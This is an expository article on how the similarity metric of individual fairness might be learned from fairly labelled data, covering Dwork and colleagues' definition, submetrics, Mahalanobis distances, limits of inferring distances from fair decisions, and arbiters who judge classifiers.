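# Learning the similarity metric of individual fairness from fairly labelled data

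## What is the similarity metric, and why would anyone need to learn it?

Individual fairness is a standard for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a university place or a medical test. It requires a decision-maker to treat two people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Computer scientists study it mainly as a constraint on algorithms, which now make or inform many such decisions. To apply it, someone has to specify how similar any two people are, usually with a similarity metric. This is a function that takes two people and returns the distance between them for one task, where 0 means that they should get the same treatment. Each task needs its own metric, because two people can be similar as borrowers but very different as candidates for heart surgery.

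The better-known alternative is group fairness, which compares averages across groups defined by race, sex or another sensitive attribute. One version, demographic parity, requires a decision rule to give each group the favourable outcome at the same rate. Lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a small example where this goes wrong. Two groups each have two qualified and two unqualified members. The rule accepts the qualified pair in one group and the unqualified pair in the other. It satisfies demographic parity because it accepts half of each group, but it rejects every qualified person in the second group. Individual fairness rules this out if the metric places qualified people close together regardless of group.

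### The definition

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011, usually cited by its conference date, 2012) gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. They consider decisions with an element of chance, so each person has a probability of each outcome. For any two people, the statistical distance between their outcome probabilities must be no greater than the distance between the people themselves.

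With a yes/no outcome this becomes very simple. Write h(x) for the probability that person x gets the favourable outcome, and call the rule h a predictor. Statistical distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the gaps between the two people's probabilities. When there are only two outcomes, the gap in "yes" is the same size as the gap in "no", so half their sum is one gap, and the requirement is

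|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair of people x and x'.

Suppose three people apply for a loan, and the metric puts Ana and Ben at distance 0.05, Ana and Chloe at 0.40, and Ben and Chloe at 0.42. A bank gives Ana an 80% chance of a loan, Ben 72% and Chloe 45%. Ana's and Chloe's chances differ by 0.35, which is within their distance of 0.40, and Ben's and Chloe's differ by 0.27, which is within their distance of 0.42. But Ana's and Ben's differ by 0.08, which is more than their distance of 0.05, so the bank violates individual fairness for that pair. It can fix this by raising Ben's chance to 75% or lowering Ana's to 77%.

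Banks do not usually decide loans at random, but the probabilities are included because it is very hard for a yes-or-no rule to satisfy the inequality. The outcomes for any two people on opposite sides of its cut-off differ by 1, so the distance between those people must be at least 1. In a population where any two people are linked by a chain of others, each only slightly different from the next, such a rule would have to accept everybody or nobody.

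The inequality only limits how much people's chances can differ. People who are far apart under the metric may still get the same chance, so a bank that gives everyone a 50% chance is fair under any metric. The inequality also doesn't determine who should get the higher chance, because replacing every h(x) with 1 − h(x) leaves the size of every gap unchanged. Dwork and colleagues give an example from advertising, where a firm looking for customers with good credit and another looking for customers with poor credit can use the same metric of creditworthiness.

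The metric d only has to satisfy three conditions. Distances can't be negative, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, and everyone must be at distance 0 from themselves. Mathematicians usually also require the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, but the definition works without it. Two different people can also be at distance 0, and often should be if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

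All of this assumes that there is a right answer about who is similar to whom. The true metric, written d*, is the one that gives this answer. Dwork and colleagues describe the metric as expressing ground truth or, where that is unavailable, the best approximation society can agree on.

### What a known metric makes possible

Someone who has the metric can compute the most useful predictor that is still fair. The bank specifies its loss for each person and each outcome, then finds the probabilities that minimise the expected loss while satisfying the inequality for every pair. Dwork and colleagues showed that this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, the expected loss is a weighted sum of them, and each fairness constraint splits into two linear ones, h(x) − h(x') ≤ d(x, x') and h(x') − h(x) ≤ d(x, x').

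Suppose a loan to Ana or to Ben earns the bank 1 unit and a loan to Chloe loses it 3. With no fairness constraint, the bank lends to Ana and Ben, refuses Chloe, and earns 2. With the constraint, it does best by giving Ana a 40% chance of a loan, Ben 42% and Chloe none, for expected earnings of 0.82. The bank satisfies the constraint by refusing Ana and Ben most of the time, and Chloe still gets no loan. If the loss on Chloe's loan were small enough, the same program would raise all three people's chances.

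The program's size grows with the number of people. This is manageable for a list of actual applicants but less so for every possible applicant, since, as de Raaij points out, m yes/no features already allow 2^m different individuals. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relaxed the requirement to cover people outside the original list. They let a small share of pairs violate the inequality and allowed a little slack on the rest, and they proved that this weaker fairness carries over from a large enough sample to the population it was drawn from. Their learning algorithms still require the metric as an input.

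A known metric also lets an outsider audit a predictor. For each pair of people, the auditor compares the gap between their predictions with the distance between them under the metric, and lists the violations. Dwork and colleagues note that this works even when the metric uses information that the decision-making algorithm never had.

### Metrics that err on the safe side

In practice the bank or the auditor would use a metric estimated from data in place of the true one, and it would be wrong in places. The direction of the error matters a great deal. Below is the bank's calculation again with the true distances, with distances to Chloe that are too small, and with ones that are too large. The distance between Ana and Ben stays at 0.05 throughout.

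| Distance to Chloe (from Ana, from Ben) | Best chances for Ana, Ben, Chloe | Bank's expected gain | Fair under the true metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.40, 0.42 | 0.40, 0.42, 0 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Understated: 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Overstated: 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0 | 1.20 | No |

Understating the distances leaves the bank 0.22 units worse off, but the guarantee still holds. Overstating them earns the bank more, but the guarantee fails for two pairs. In general, if an estimated metric d' never exceeds d*, then any predictor h that is fair under d' satisfies |h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d'(x, x') ≤ d*(x, x'), so it is also fair under d*.

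In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) built a theory of learning on this observation. She called such a metric a submetric, meaning that it never overstates the true distance between two people. She works with α-submetrics, which may overstate a distance by at most a small amount α. Subtracting α from every distance, and replacing any negative result with 0, removes the overstatement.

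A metric that puts everybody at distance 0 is trivially safe, since it is a submetric of every metric, but the only predictors it permits treat everyone identically. Ilvento therefore also measures how much of the true distance a submetric keeps. A submetric is (β, c)-nontrivial if at least a fraction β of pairs keep at least a fraction c of their true distance. The understated metric in the table does well by this measure, since every pair keeps at least 70%.

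An auditor who uses a submetric will never pass an unfair predictor, but may raise false alarms. The bank's repaired predictor, with chances of 80%, 75% and 45%, is fair under the true metric. An auditor who believed that Ana and Chloe were only 0.30 apart would still object to the gap of 0.35 between their chances.

### Mahalanobis distance

A metric on a thousand people is a list of 499,500 numbers, one for each pair, and it is silent about the next applicant. Most attempts to learn one therefore assume a formula with fewer unknowns. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. It applies to people described by numerical features and has the form

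d(x, x') = √((x − x')ᵀ K (x − x')),

where x − x' is the list of differences between the two people's features and K is a square matrix. K must be positive semi-definite, which means that the quantity under the root can never be negative. With two features, and differences a and b, that quantity is k₁₁a² + 2k₁₂ab + k₂₂b². The numbers k₁₁ and k₂₂ set how much each feature counts alone, and k₁₂ sets how much the combination counts.

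If the features are monthly income and monthly rent, in thousands of dollars, one applicant might earn 5 and pay 2, a second earn 4 and pay 1, and a third earn 4 and pay 2. When k₁₁ and k₂₂ are both 0.01 and k₁₂ is 0, the distance is a tenth of the ordinary straight-line distance, so the first applicant is 0.14 from the second and 0.10 from the third. If k₁₂ is changed to −0.01, the distance becomes 0.1 × |a − b|, a tenth of the difference in what people have left after rent. The first two applicants both have 3 left, so the distance between them falls to 0. The third has 2 left and stays at 0.10 from the first. Changing one entry of the matrix has made the second applicant, rather than the third, the most similar to the first.

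Learning the metric now means estimating K, which has three unknowns for two features and 55 for ten. Papers write the distance slightly differently. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) transforms the features by a matrix A and takes the straight-line distance between the results, which is equivalent to using K = AᵀA. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the square root and applies the formula to features extracted by a neural network instead of the raw data. Using extracted features eases a restriction of the raw-data version, in which a $1,000 gap in income counts as much between two rich applicants as between two poor ones, though it is not obvious that it should.

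### Where the metric was supposed to come from

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulatory body would typically impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The bank would not choose its own, because the framework does not rely on trusting the firm that wants the classification. The metric would be public and open to continual revision. Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to such a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of the framework, and closed the paper with ideas for building one.

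Some of the material for a metric already exists. Lenders use credit scores, colleges combine test scores with grades, and some admissions offices add points to the scores of students from disadvantaged groups. For the remaining distances, the paper says that existing machine-learning techniques could do much of the work of setting them when both people belong to the same protected group, or both to the general population. When the two people come from different groups, the builder may need human insight and knowledge of the domain. For example, a three-year credit history may mean something different for a recent immigrant than for someone who has lived in the country for forty years, and the builder can't see that difference from the records alone.

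One way to combine the two sources is to build a metric on the general population, then use the experts' knowledge to match each member of the protected group to someone in that population. The experts might match the immigrant with three years of flawless payments to a long-settled applicant with ten, and she would then have the same distances to everyone else as that applicant.

Because expert knowledge is hard to obtain, Dwork and colleagues asked how much of it is needed. Suppose a panel of experts can state the true distance d*(x, y) for any pair. They asked how many pairs the panel must judge before someone can compute a metric d that, for every pair, is at most C times too large or C times too small. They left the question open, but suggested that research on spanners, which are compact representations of metrics, might help, especially if one tolerates arbitrary errors on a certain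 fraction of pairs. Dividing such a d by C would also give a submetric, since no distance would exceed its true value, and each would keep at least 1/C² of that value, or a quarter when C is 2. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) did early work on learning with a limited number of queries to an unknown metric, though their guarantee protects subpopulations rather than individuals.

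The official metrics had not appeared by 2020, when Mukherjee and colleagues wrote that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most machine-learning tasks, and that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), finds that individual fairness is still underrepresented in real deployments and attributes its rarity in applied work to the difficulty of specifying similarity. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, by Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), still describes the metric as the bottleneck.

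Writing a similarity metric by hand is hard, and more effort may not help. De Raaij notes that it is unclear which features should count, and the law restricts the use of some of them. One shortcut is to measure similarity by merit, so that two borrowers who would both repay are at distance 0. Gillen and colleagues object that fairness and merit can conflict, for instance when a college wants to offset historical disadvantage or a lender should disregard traits that nobody can change. They also suspect that the people best placed to judge may be unable to express a metric in numbers but may still "know unfairness when they see it".

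### The proposal to learn it from fairly labelled data

If people can judge cases but cannot write the function, the natural approach is to infer the function from cases they have judged. Rothblum and Yona proposed this in a single sentence at the end of their 2018 paper. Throughout the paper they assumed the metric was known, which they considered natural in domains such as credit and insurance, where risk scores exist. For other domains, they suggested investigating whether machine learning could recover a similarity metric from "fairly labeled data".

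The proposal does not define "fairly labelled data". A labelled example in machine learning is a case with an answer attached, but the proposal does not specify what the answer is about or who gives it. It also leaves open whether such data would make the metric identifiable, meaning that enough data would rule out every other metric. This gap is serious because, according to Olson and colleagues, turning observed data into a distance is an ill-posed problem without some further constraint, which the labels would have to supply.

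Research since 2018 suggests five readings. Several involve an arbiter, a person or panel assumed to be able to judge fairness or similarity correctly for the task.

- Fair decisions: the outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that a fair decision-maker gave to particular people.
- Approved classifiers: an arbiter accepts or rejects whole decision rules, as Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, suppose.
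- Similarity comparisons: an arbiter answers triplet queries, which ask whether person A is more similar to B or to C; Ilvento and Olson and colleagues use these.
- Comparable groups or pairs: someone picks out people who differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, one of the kinds of data that Mukherjee and colleagues use.
- Reported violations: an arbiter names pairs that a predictor treated too differently, without saying by how much, as in the work of Gillen and colleagues.

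These labels give different information about d*. If a fair lender gives two people chances of 0.80 and 0.45, their distance is at least 0.35. If an arbiter reports a violation between chances of 0.80 and 0.72, the distance is below 0.08. The answer to a triplet query shows which of two distances is larger, but not the size of either. A pair labelled comparable has a distance at or near 0. Each of these inferences holds only if whoever supplied the label judged correctly.

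## What do fair decisions reveal about the metric behind them?

Read most literally, "fairly labelled data" is a record of fair decisions. A lender uses a predictor h that is fair under the true metric d*, and an observer who doesn't know d* tries to infer it from the decisions. Suppose first that the observer sees each applicant's exact chance of a loan, h(x), and that h is fair for every pair of applicants. Real records contain much less information, but the metric is not identifiable even from these ideal ones.

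### Fair decisions only set minimum distances

Fairness requires d*(x, x') ≥ |h(x) − h(x')|, so the decisions for two applicants reveal only a minimum distance between them. If the lender gives two people chances of 0.9 and 0.7, their distance could be 0.2, 0.5 or 1. If it is 0.5 or 1, fairness would have allowed a larger gap between their chances.

More data of the same kind can raise these minimum distances but can never set a maximum. If a metric fits the decisions, every metric with larger distances fits them too. The extreme case is the metric that puts any two different people at distance 1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and every predictor is fair under this metric, including one that lends to men and refuses women. It therefore fits any record of fair decisions, however long. (Distances above 1 would have the same effect as distances of 1, so from here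 on every distance is at most 1.)

To find violations, an auditor needs to know the largest gap the metric allows between two people, which fair decisions don't reveal. They can only show that a predictor's gaps are acceptable. If a fair lender's decisions for two applicants differed by 0.2, then a gap of 0.2 or less between them is acceptable in any other predictor. A gap of 0.3 might be a violation, or the metric might allow it even though the fair lender never used a gap that large.

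An observer who knows what the lender wanted can sometimes work out exact distances. In the earlier example, the bank's best fair choice was to give Ana, Ben and Chloe chances of 40%, 42% and 0%. Suppose the observer knows what each loan earns or loses, and that only fairness limited the bank's choice. The bank would have gained by raising Ana's chance slightly. That would have moved her chance closer to Ben's, so only her distance from Chloe can have prevented it, and that distance must be exactly 0.40. Ben's chance shows only that he is either exactly 0.42 from Chloe or exactly 0.02 from Ana. These inferences fail if the bank had some other reason for its choice, such as a limit on total lending.

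### The smallest metric that fits

Without such knowledge, the observer could simply treat the minimum distances as if they were exact. For a single predictor h, this gives the metric

d_h(x, x') = |h(x) − h(x')|.

The smallest metric that fits a fair predictor's decisions sets the distance between two individuals to the gap between their decisions. These gaps never exceed the distances under the true metric d*, so this metric is a submetric of d*. It is safe to use because any predictor that is fair under it is also fair under d*.

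The estimated metric d_h is also very restrictive. A new predictor g is fair under d_h if |g(x) − g(x')| ≤ |h(x) − h(x')| for every pair. Two people with the same old score must then get the same new score, so g can depend on a person only through h(x). It must also be a 1-Lipschitz function of the old score, so a change in the old score produces at most an equal change in the new one. A new lender may shift the old scores, squeeze them together or reverse their order, but can't use any information about applicants that the old scores left out. If the old lender looked only at income, the estimated metric puts any two applicants with equal incomes at distance 0, even if one of them has defaulted on five loans. If the old lender gave everyone a 50% chance, the estimated distance is 0 for every pair, and the new lender must also treat everyone alike.

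Dwork and colleagues noted that applying any further rule to the outcome of a fair decision, even a random rule, gives another fair decision. With a yes/no outcome, such a rule sets how often an old "yes" becomes a new "yes" and how often an old "no" does, so a person's new chance of a "yes" is a straight-line function of the old one. The metric d_h permits these predictors and some others, such as g(x) = |h(x) − 0.5|, which gives the highest chances to people at either end of the old scale.

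An observer who has seen several fair predictors can improve the estimate by taking, for each pair, the largest gap that any of them produced. Ilvento shows that combining submetrics this way gives another submetric. Each additional fair predictor can only raise the estimate toward d*, never past it. But the method depends heavily on every predictor being fair, because an unfair gap raises the estimate for that pair above d*, and no later fair decision can lower it.

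### An example with three applicants

The true distances between three new applicants, A, B and C, are 0.3 for A and B, 0.4 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. A fair lender has applied three different rules to them.

| | Chances for A, B, C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rule 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rule 3 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
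| Largest gap | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| True distance | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An observer who has seen only rule 1 estimates the distances as 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Under this estimate B and C must always get the same chance, so the observer would wrongly reject rule 2, which is fair but separates them by 0.4. Once the observer has also seen rule 2, the estimates become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Rule 3 then raises the estimate for A and B to 0.3, and all three estimates are correct.

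The observer cannot know this, because all three rules would also be fair if every distance were 1, and the records would be identical.

Rule 1 is redundant, since rules 2 and 3 give the right answer without it. But no single rule could be enough, because chances lie on a line. Under any one rule, the largest of the three gaps is therefore the sum of the other two, and 0.4 is not the sum of 0.3 and 0.3.

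### What all the fair predictors together would reveal

The estimates in the example reached the true distances because, for every pair, some rule gave the two individuals decisions that differed by the full distance between them. If d* obeys the triangle inequality, an observer who could see every predictor that is fair under d* would recover d* exactly by recording the largest gap between predictions for each pair.

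To see why, choose a person r and give everyone a chance equal to their distance from r:

h(x) = d*(r, x).

By the triangle inequality, d*(r, x) ≤ d*(r, x') + d*(x', x), and the same holds with x and x' exchanged. Together these give |d*(r, x) − d*(r, x')| ≤ d*(x, x'), so h is fair. The predictor h gives r a chance of 0 and any other person y a chance of d*(r, y), so their chances differ by exactly the distance between them. Since r could be anyone, every pair of people has some fair predictor under which their chances differ by their full distance. Rule 3 is h with A as r.

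One such predictor gives all the distances from r. For a thousand people, 999 well-chosen predictors would give all 499,500 distances. Ilvento uses the same inequality to build submetrics from distances to a chosen person, and points out that using a single person can miss differences between others. If two people are equally far from r, the distance between them can be anything from 0 to twice their distance from r. In rule 3, B and C both get 0.3, so the distance between them could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

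Dwork and colleagues proved a more general result about groups, to find out when individual fairness guarantees demographic parity. Under a fair predictor, the largest possible difference between two groups' average outcomes is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. When each group is one person, it is the distance between the two people.

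If d* does not obey the triangle inequality, the largest gap a fair predictor can put between two people can be smaller than the distance d* assigns them. Suppose B and C are 0.8 apart and A is 0.3 from each of them. A fair predictor can separate B from A by at most 0.3 and A from C by at most 0.3, so it can separate B from C by at most 0.6. In general, the largest gap between two people equals the length of the shortest path between them, where a path may pass through other people and its length is the sum of the distances along the way, capped at 1.

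The observer can use these shortest-path distances instead of d* because the two metrics permit exactly the same predictors. If a predictor is fair under d*, its predictions differ by at most the length of each step along a path, so they differ by at most the path's total length between its endpoints. A predictor that is fair under the shortest-path distances is also fair under d*, because the shortest path is never longer than the direct step. The same predictors are therefore fair whether the distance between B and C is taken to be 0.8 or 0.6.

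The full set of fair predictors contains everything about the metric that matters for fairness, but in practice nobody supplies the full set. A lender chooses rules because they make money, and has no reason to try the ones from which an observer would learn most. Rule 3, for example, refuses A outright and favours the others according to how different they are from A, and a lender would have little reason to do that. With any smaller collection of rules, the observer can't tell whether a larger gap in treatment would have been unfair or whether the lender never wanted one.

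### When the records show only yes or no

Real records usually show who got a loan but not each person's chance of getting one. Suppose two identical applicants each have a 50% chance and the lender draws their outcomes independently. Half the time, one gets the loan and the other doesn't. An observer who treated those outcomes as scores of 1 and 0 would put the applicants at distance 1 when their true distance is 0, and overestimating distance is the dangerous kind of error.

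The frequency with which two people receive different outcomes is not a good guide to how much their chances differ. If they have chances p and q of a positive decision, independent draws give them different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is 50% when both chances are 0.5, and 53% when the chances are 0.8 and 0.45, even though the latter differ by 0.35.

The records are more informative if the lender uses the same random draw for everyone. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, studied ways to turn a predictor's probabilities into fixed yes/no decisions. An existing method gives each person a random threshold, independent of any other person's, and approves those whose probability exceeds their threshold. Wu and colleagues proved that this can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for each applicant. In their example, everyone's probability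 is just above or just below 50%, and any two people get different decisions about half the time.

They also analysed a simpler method, in which the lender randomly draws one threshold between 0 and 1 and applies it to everybody. Two people then get different decisions only if the threshold falls between their chances of approval, which happens with probability |h(x) − h(x')|. This preserves fairness on average over the draws, and identical people always get the same decision. However, the number of approvals can vary widely between draws. If everyone has a 50% chance, the lender approves either everyone or no one.

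An observer who knew the lender worked this way could conclude that any two people who got different decisions had different chances, and so were not at distance 0. To find out how far apart they were, the observer would still have to see the same people under many new thresholds.

With independent draws, the observer has to estimate each person's chance from repeated decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, shows how many this takes. The average of n yes/no labels misses the true chance by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer sets ε to 0.05 and the probability to 0.05, and solves for n:

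n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738.

That is the number of independent labels needed for one person. The bound is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385. But for all the estimates for a thousand applicants to be right at once, with the same 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires 2,120 labels per applicant, or over two million in total. Even then, the errors in two people's estimated chances can add up, so the gap between them can be wrong by as much as 0.10. To be sure of having a submetric, the observer would have to subtract 0.10 from every gap, and would lose all evidence of distances smaller than that.

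Nobody applies for the same loan 738 times, so in practice the observer has to pool people, using one applicant's outcome as evidence about another's chance. Ordinary statistical models do this. Fitting a logistic regression, for instance, means assuming that chances change smoothly with income and the model's other features. The observer is then assuming that the lender treated certain people alike, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimated gaps between applicants' chances will be wrong too.

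Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for h(x) that are valid for any population and predictor. If no two people have exactly the same features, the average length of such an interval cannot fall below a certain level, however much data the observer collects. When everyone's chance is 0.5, a 95% interval must average at least 0.95 in length. An observer could match this without looking at the data, by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 on 95% of occasions and an empty interval on the rest.

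Two very different populations can produce the same lending records if each person appears only once. In the first, everyone has a 50% chance of getting a loan. In the second, half the people, scattered at random, are certain to get one and the rest are certain to be refused. The distances between people could all be 0 in the first population, but in the second a fair lender's decisions imply a distance of 1 between every approved person and every refused one.

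Repeated descriptions make the problem easier. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when there are only finitely many possible descriptions of a person, valid intervals can shrink towards zero length as the data grow. Lee and Barber (2021) showed in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that the intervals can shrink only if the number of distinct descriptions covering most of the population is well below the square of the number of records.

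The square arises because the method relies on finding people in the data who have the same description. The observer starts with a guess at h, which can come from any model, and checks it against these matches. Two or more labels for one description are enough to separate the error in the guess from the randomness of the labels. With 10,000 records and 20 yes/no features, and every combination equally common, about 48 pairs of people would match exactly. With 30 features the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.05, so there would usually be nothing to check the guess against. The interval is short only if the guess is good. If the lender knew something that the 20 features leave out, two people with the same description may have had different chances, and the observer would be estimating an average of the two.

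Comparing large groups is much easier. Suppose a fair lender approves 70% of one large group and 40% of another. The average chances of approval in the two groups then differ by about 0.30, so by a theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the earthmover distance between the groups is at least about 0.30. If the groups are the same size, any way of pairing their members gives an average distance of at least about 0.30 between the two people in a pair. The observer can learn this from one decision per person, but doesn't learn which individuals are far apart.

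### Hidden counterparts

Limited computation is an obstacle, as well as lack of data. Rothblum and Yona constructed two kinds of metric that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, even when given a complete formula for the distances.

In a simplified version of the construction, each person has n yes/no features, and the last feature determines the correct decision. For a lender, that feature might be whether the person would repay. Under one kind of metric, any two different people are at distance 1. The other kind is the same, except that each person who would repay is at distance 0 from a "hidden counterpart" who would not.

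Both kinds use the same formula, which includes a published string y of 2n zeros and ones. The distance between two people who have the same last feature is 1. For two people whose last features differ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Write down a string of n − 1 zeros and ones that marks which of the other features the two people differ on.
2. Feed this string into a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches short random strings into longer ones that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random strings.
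3. If the output is y, the distance is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

To make a metric with counterparts, the designer picks a secret short string, feeds it into the generator, and publishes the output as y. Each person's counterpart is the person who differs from them on the features that the secret string marks and on the last feature. To make a metric without counterparts, the designer publishes a truly random y. There are 2^(2n) possible values of y but only 2^(n−1) short strings to feed into the generator, so a random y is almost certainly not one of the generator's outputs, in which case no two people are at distance 0.

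Anyone can use the formula to compute the distance between any two people. But an algorithm would have to break the generator to find a person's counterpart, or even to discover whether counterparts exist. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as cryptographers generally assume.

Rothblum and Yona used this to prove that perfectly fair learning can be hard. If there are no counterparts, a lender can approve exactly the people who would repay without violating any constraint. If there are counterparts, the lender must give both members of each pair the same chance of approval. The errors on the two people then add up to 1 whatever that chance is, so the average error is ½, which is no better than guessing. An efficient learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so if it must be fair to every pair, its predictor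 will have error ½ even when a perfect one is available.

The result depends on requiring fairness for every pair. If the learner may violate the constraint for a small share of pairs, the problem is no longer hard, because counterparts are a tiny fraction of all pairs. An algorithm with exponential time could also solve the original problem by checking every pair of people. Rothblum and Yona themselves call the metrics "arguably contrived".

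The construction suggests a limit on what an observer could learn about the metric from examples, although the proof doesn't establish one, because its learner already has the metric. Suppose the observer receives exact distances for randomly chosen pairs, which is far better data than fair decisions. With 40 yes/no features there are about 1.1 trillion possible people, and a billion random pairs would have less than a 0.1% chance of including a pair of counterparts. The observer would almost certainly see only distances of 1 and conclude that any two people are at distance 1. This estimate would be correct for nearly all pairs, but it would let a lender treat every person unfairly in comparison with somebody else.

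Examples of typical pairs can support a claim about most pairs, but not about all pairs unless something limits which metrics are possible. Because of the cryptography, even an observer who had the metric's exact formula could not efficiently check whether it places any pairs at distance 0. An observer who saw only fair decisions could not find out even with unlimited computing, because any predictor that is fair when counterparts exist is also fair when they don't, so the same decisions fit both metrics.

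### What would settle the metric

Rothblum and Yona asked whether there are natural classes of metrics for which perfectly fair learning is not hard. Restricting the class also makes the metric easier to estimate, because evidence about one pair then applies to others. Suppose the distance between two applicants is k times the difference in their monthly incomes, in thousands of dollars, and only k is unknown. If a fair lender gives applicants who earn $5,000 and $4,000 a month chances of 0.8 and 0.7, then k is at least 0.1. This sets a minimum distance for every pair with different incomes, including people who have never applied.

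But k still has no maximum. Mahalanobis distances have the same problem. Multiplying the matrix K by 4 doubles every distance, and the new metric still fits any fair decisions that the old one fit. Restricting the metric to a family is not enough unless the family also fixes the scale.

Choosing the smallest metric solves this, and in the income example it selects k = 0.1. The result is a submetric as long as the formula is right. If $1,000 matters less between two rich applicants than between two poor ones, a value of k learned from poor applicants will overstate the distances between rich ones. The smallest metric with no formula, d_h, avoids this risk, but it gives no positive distance to anyone outside the records.

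A restricted family of metrics may also have no single smallest member. Suppose two applicants differ by 1 in income and by 1 in rent, and their chances of a loan from a fair lender differ by 0.1. A metric equal to a tenth of the difference in income fits this, and so does one equal to a tenth of the difference in rent. Neither metric is smaller than the other for every pair, so the observer needs a further reason to choose between them.

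The remaining option is to collect labels for pairs of similar people. These labels give maximum distances, which fair decisions cannot provide. If an expert states that B and C are at most 0.4 apart, their distance must be exactly 0.4, because the gap in rule 2 already means that it is at least 0.4. Similarity labels also limit the distance between other pairs. If A is within 0.1 of B, and B is within 0.1 of C, then no fair predictor can separate A and C by more than 0.2, even if nobody has compared them.

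Olson and colleagues combine triplet queries with a restriction to Mahalanobis distances that depend on only a few combinations of features. Ilvento's algorithm uses a small number of actual distances supplied by an arbiter. A judge who rejects a whole classifier gives a weaker kind of upper bound on distance, since the rejection shows only that the distance between some unidentified pair of people is smaller than the difference between their chances of a favourable decision.

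## What can be learned from a judge who recognises fair classifiers?

An arbiter who rejects a classifier doesn't reveal which pair of people led to the rejection, but can go on to judge other classifiers. In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork and colleagues asked what an observer could learn by questioning such an arbiter with no limit on the number of questions. Here, "fairly labelled data" means a list of classifiers, each marked "accept" or "reject", and a classifier is a predictor that gives every person a definite yes or no.

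The arbiter judges each classifier together with a context, which is whatever background the chosen definition of fairness relies on. The main example is a causal model.

### Why the arbiter needs to see a causal model

The paper grew out of counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's chances of each prediction would have been the same had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations giving each feature as a function of other features and unobserved background factors. The analyst infers a person's background factors from their record, changes the protected attribute, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

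Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also drive red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore overcharges this group. Its pricing fails the test because changing a person's race in the model changes how likely they are to own a red car.

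The verdict depends on the model, though. Suppose the insurer proposes another model, in which some unobserved fact about family background accounts for both race and taste in cars, and race itself has no effect on taste. This model can fit the same records equally well, but in it changing a person's race no longer changes their car, so the surcharge passes. The arbiter has to catch contrived models because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, even a blatantly unfair classifier can satisfy the definition when paired with one. An example is a home-loan model that uses zip code to hide racial bias.

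The arbiter would still be needed even with more data. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, built a similarity metric directly from a causal model. It puts each person at distance 0 from their "counterfactual twins", versions of that person with other values of the protected attribute. They found that neither observational nor experimental data are enough to learn this metric without knowledge of the causal model, so they turned to labels of how close people are.

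### Asking about every classifier

Dwork and colleagues call the ideal arbiter a strong oracle. It accepts a fixed set of classifier-and-context pairs and rejects all others. They write T for the set of classifiers it accepts in at least one context, and assume nothing about what those classifiers have in common.

An observer can find T by exhaustive search:

1. List every possible classifier. For n people there are 2^n.
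2. List every possible context.
3. Take each combination that satisfies the chosen definition, such as counterfactual fairness, and ask the arbiter about it.
4. Keep a classifier if the arbiter accepts it in any context.

The search must end if there are finitely many contexts, so the paper assumes a limit on their size. For causal models, this could cap the number of variables and the length of the equations. Dwork and colleagues say that the result is unsurprising once the assumption is stated, and they regard the framing as the contribution.

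The observer may have to try an enormous number of classifiers, each with many causal models. The n people are all the possible applicants, so ten yes/no features give 1,024 people and 2^1,024 classifiers, a number with 309 digits.

### From accepted classifiers to distances

Each classifier the judge accepts gives a coarse metric, in which the distance between two people is 0 if they get the same decision and 1 if they get different ones. As with any single fair predictor, these distances are only lower bounds on the true ones.

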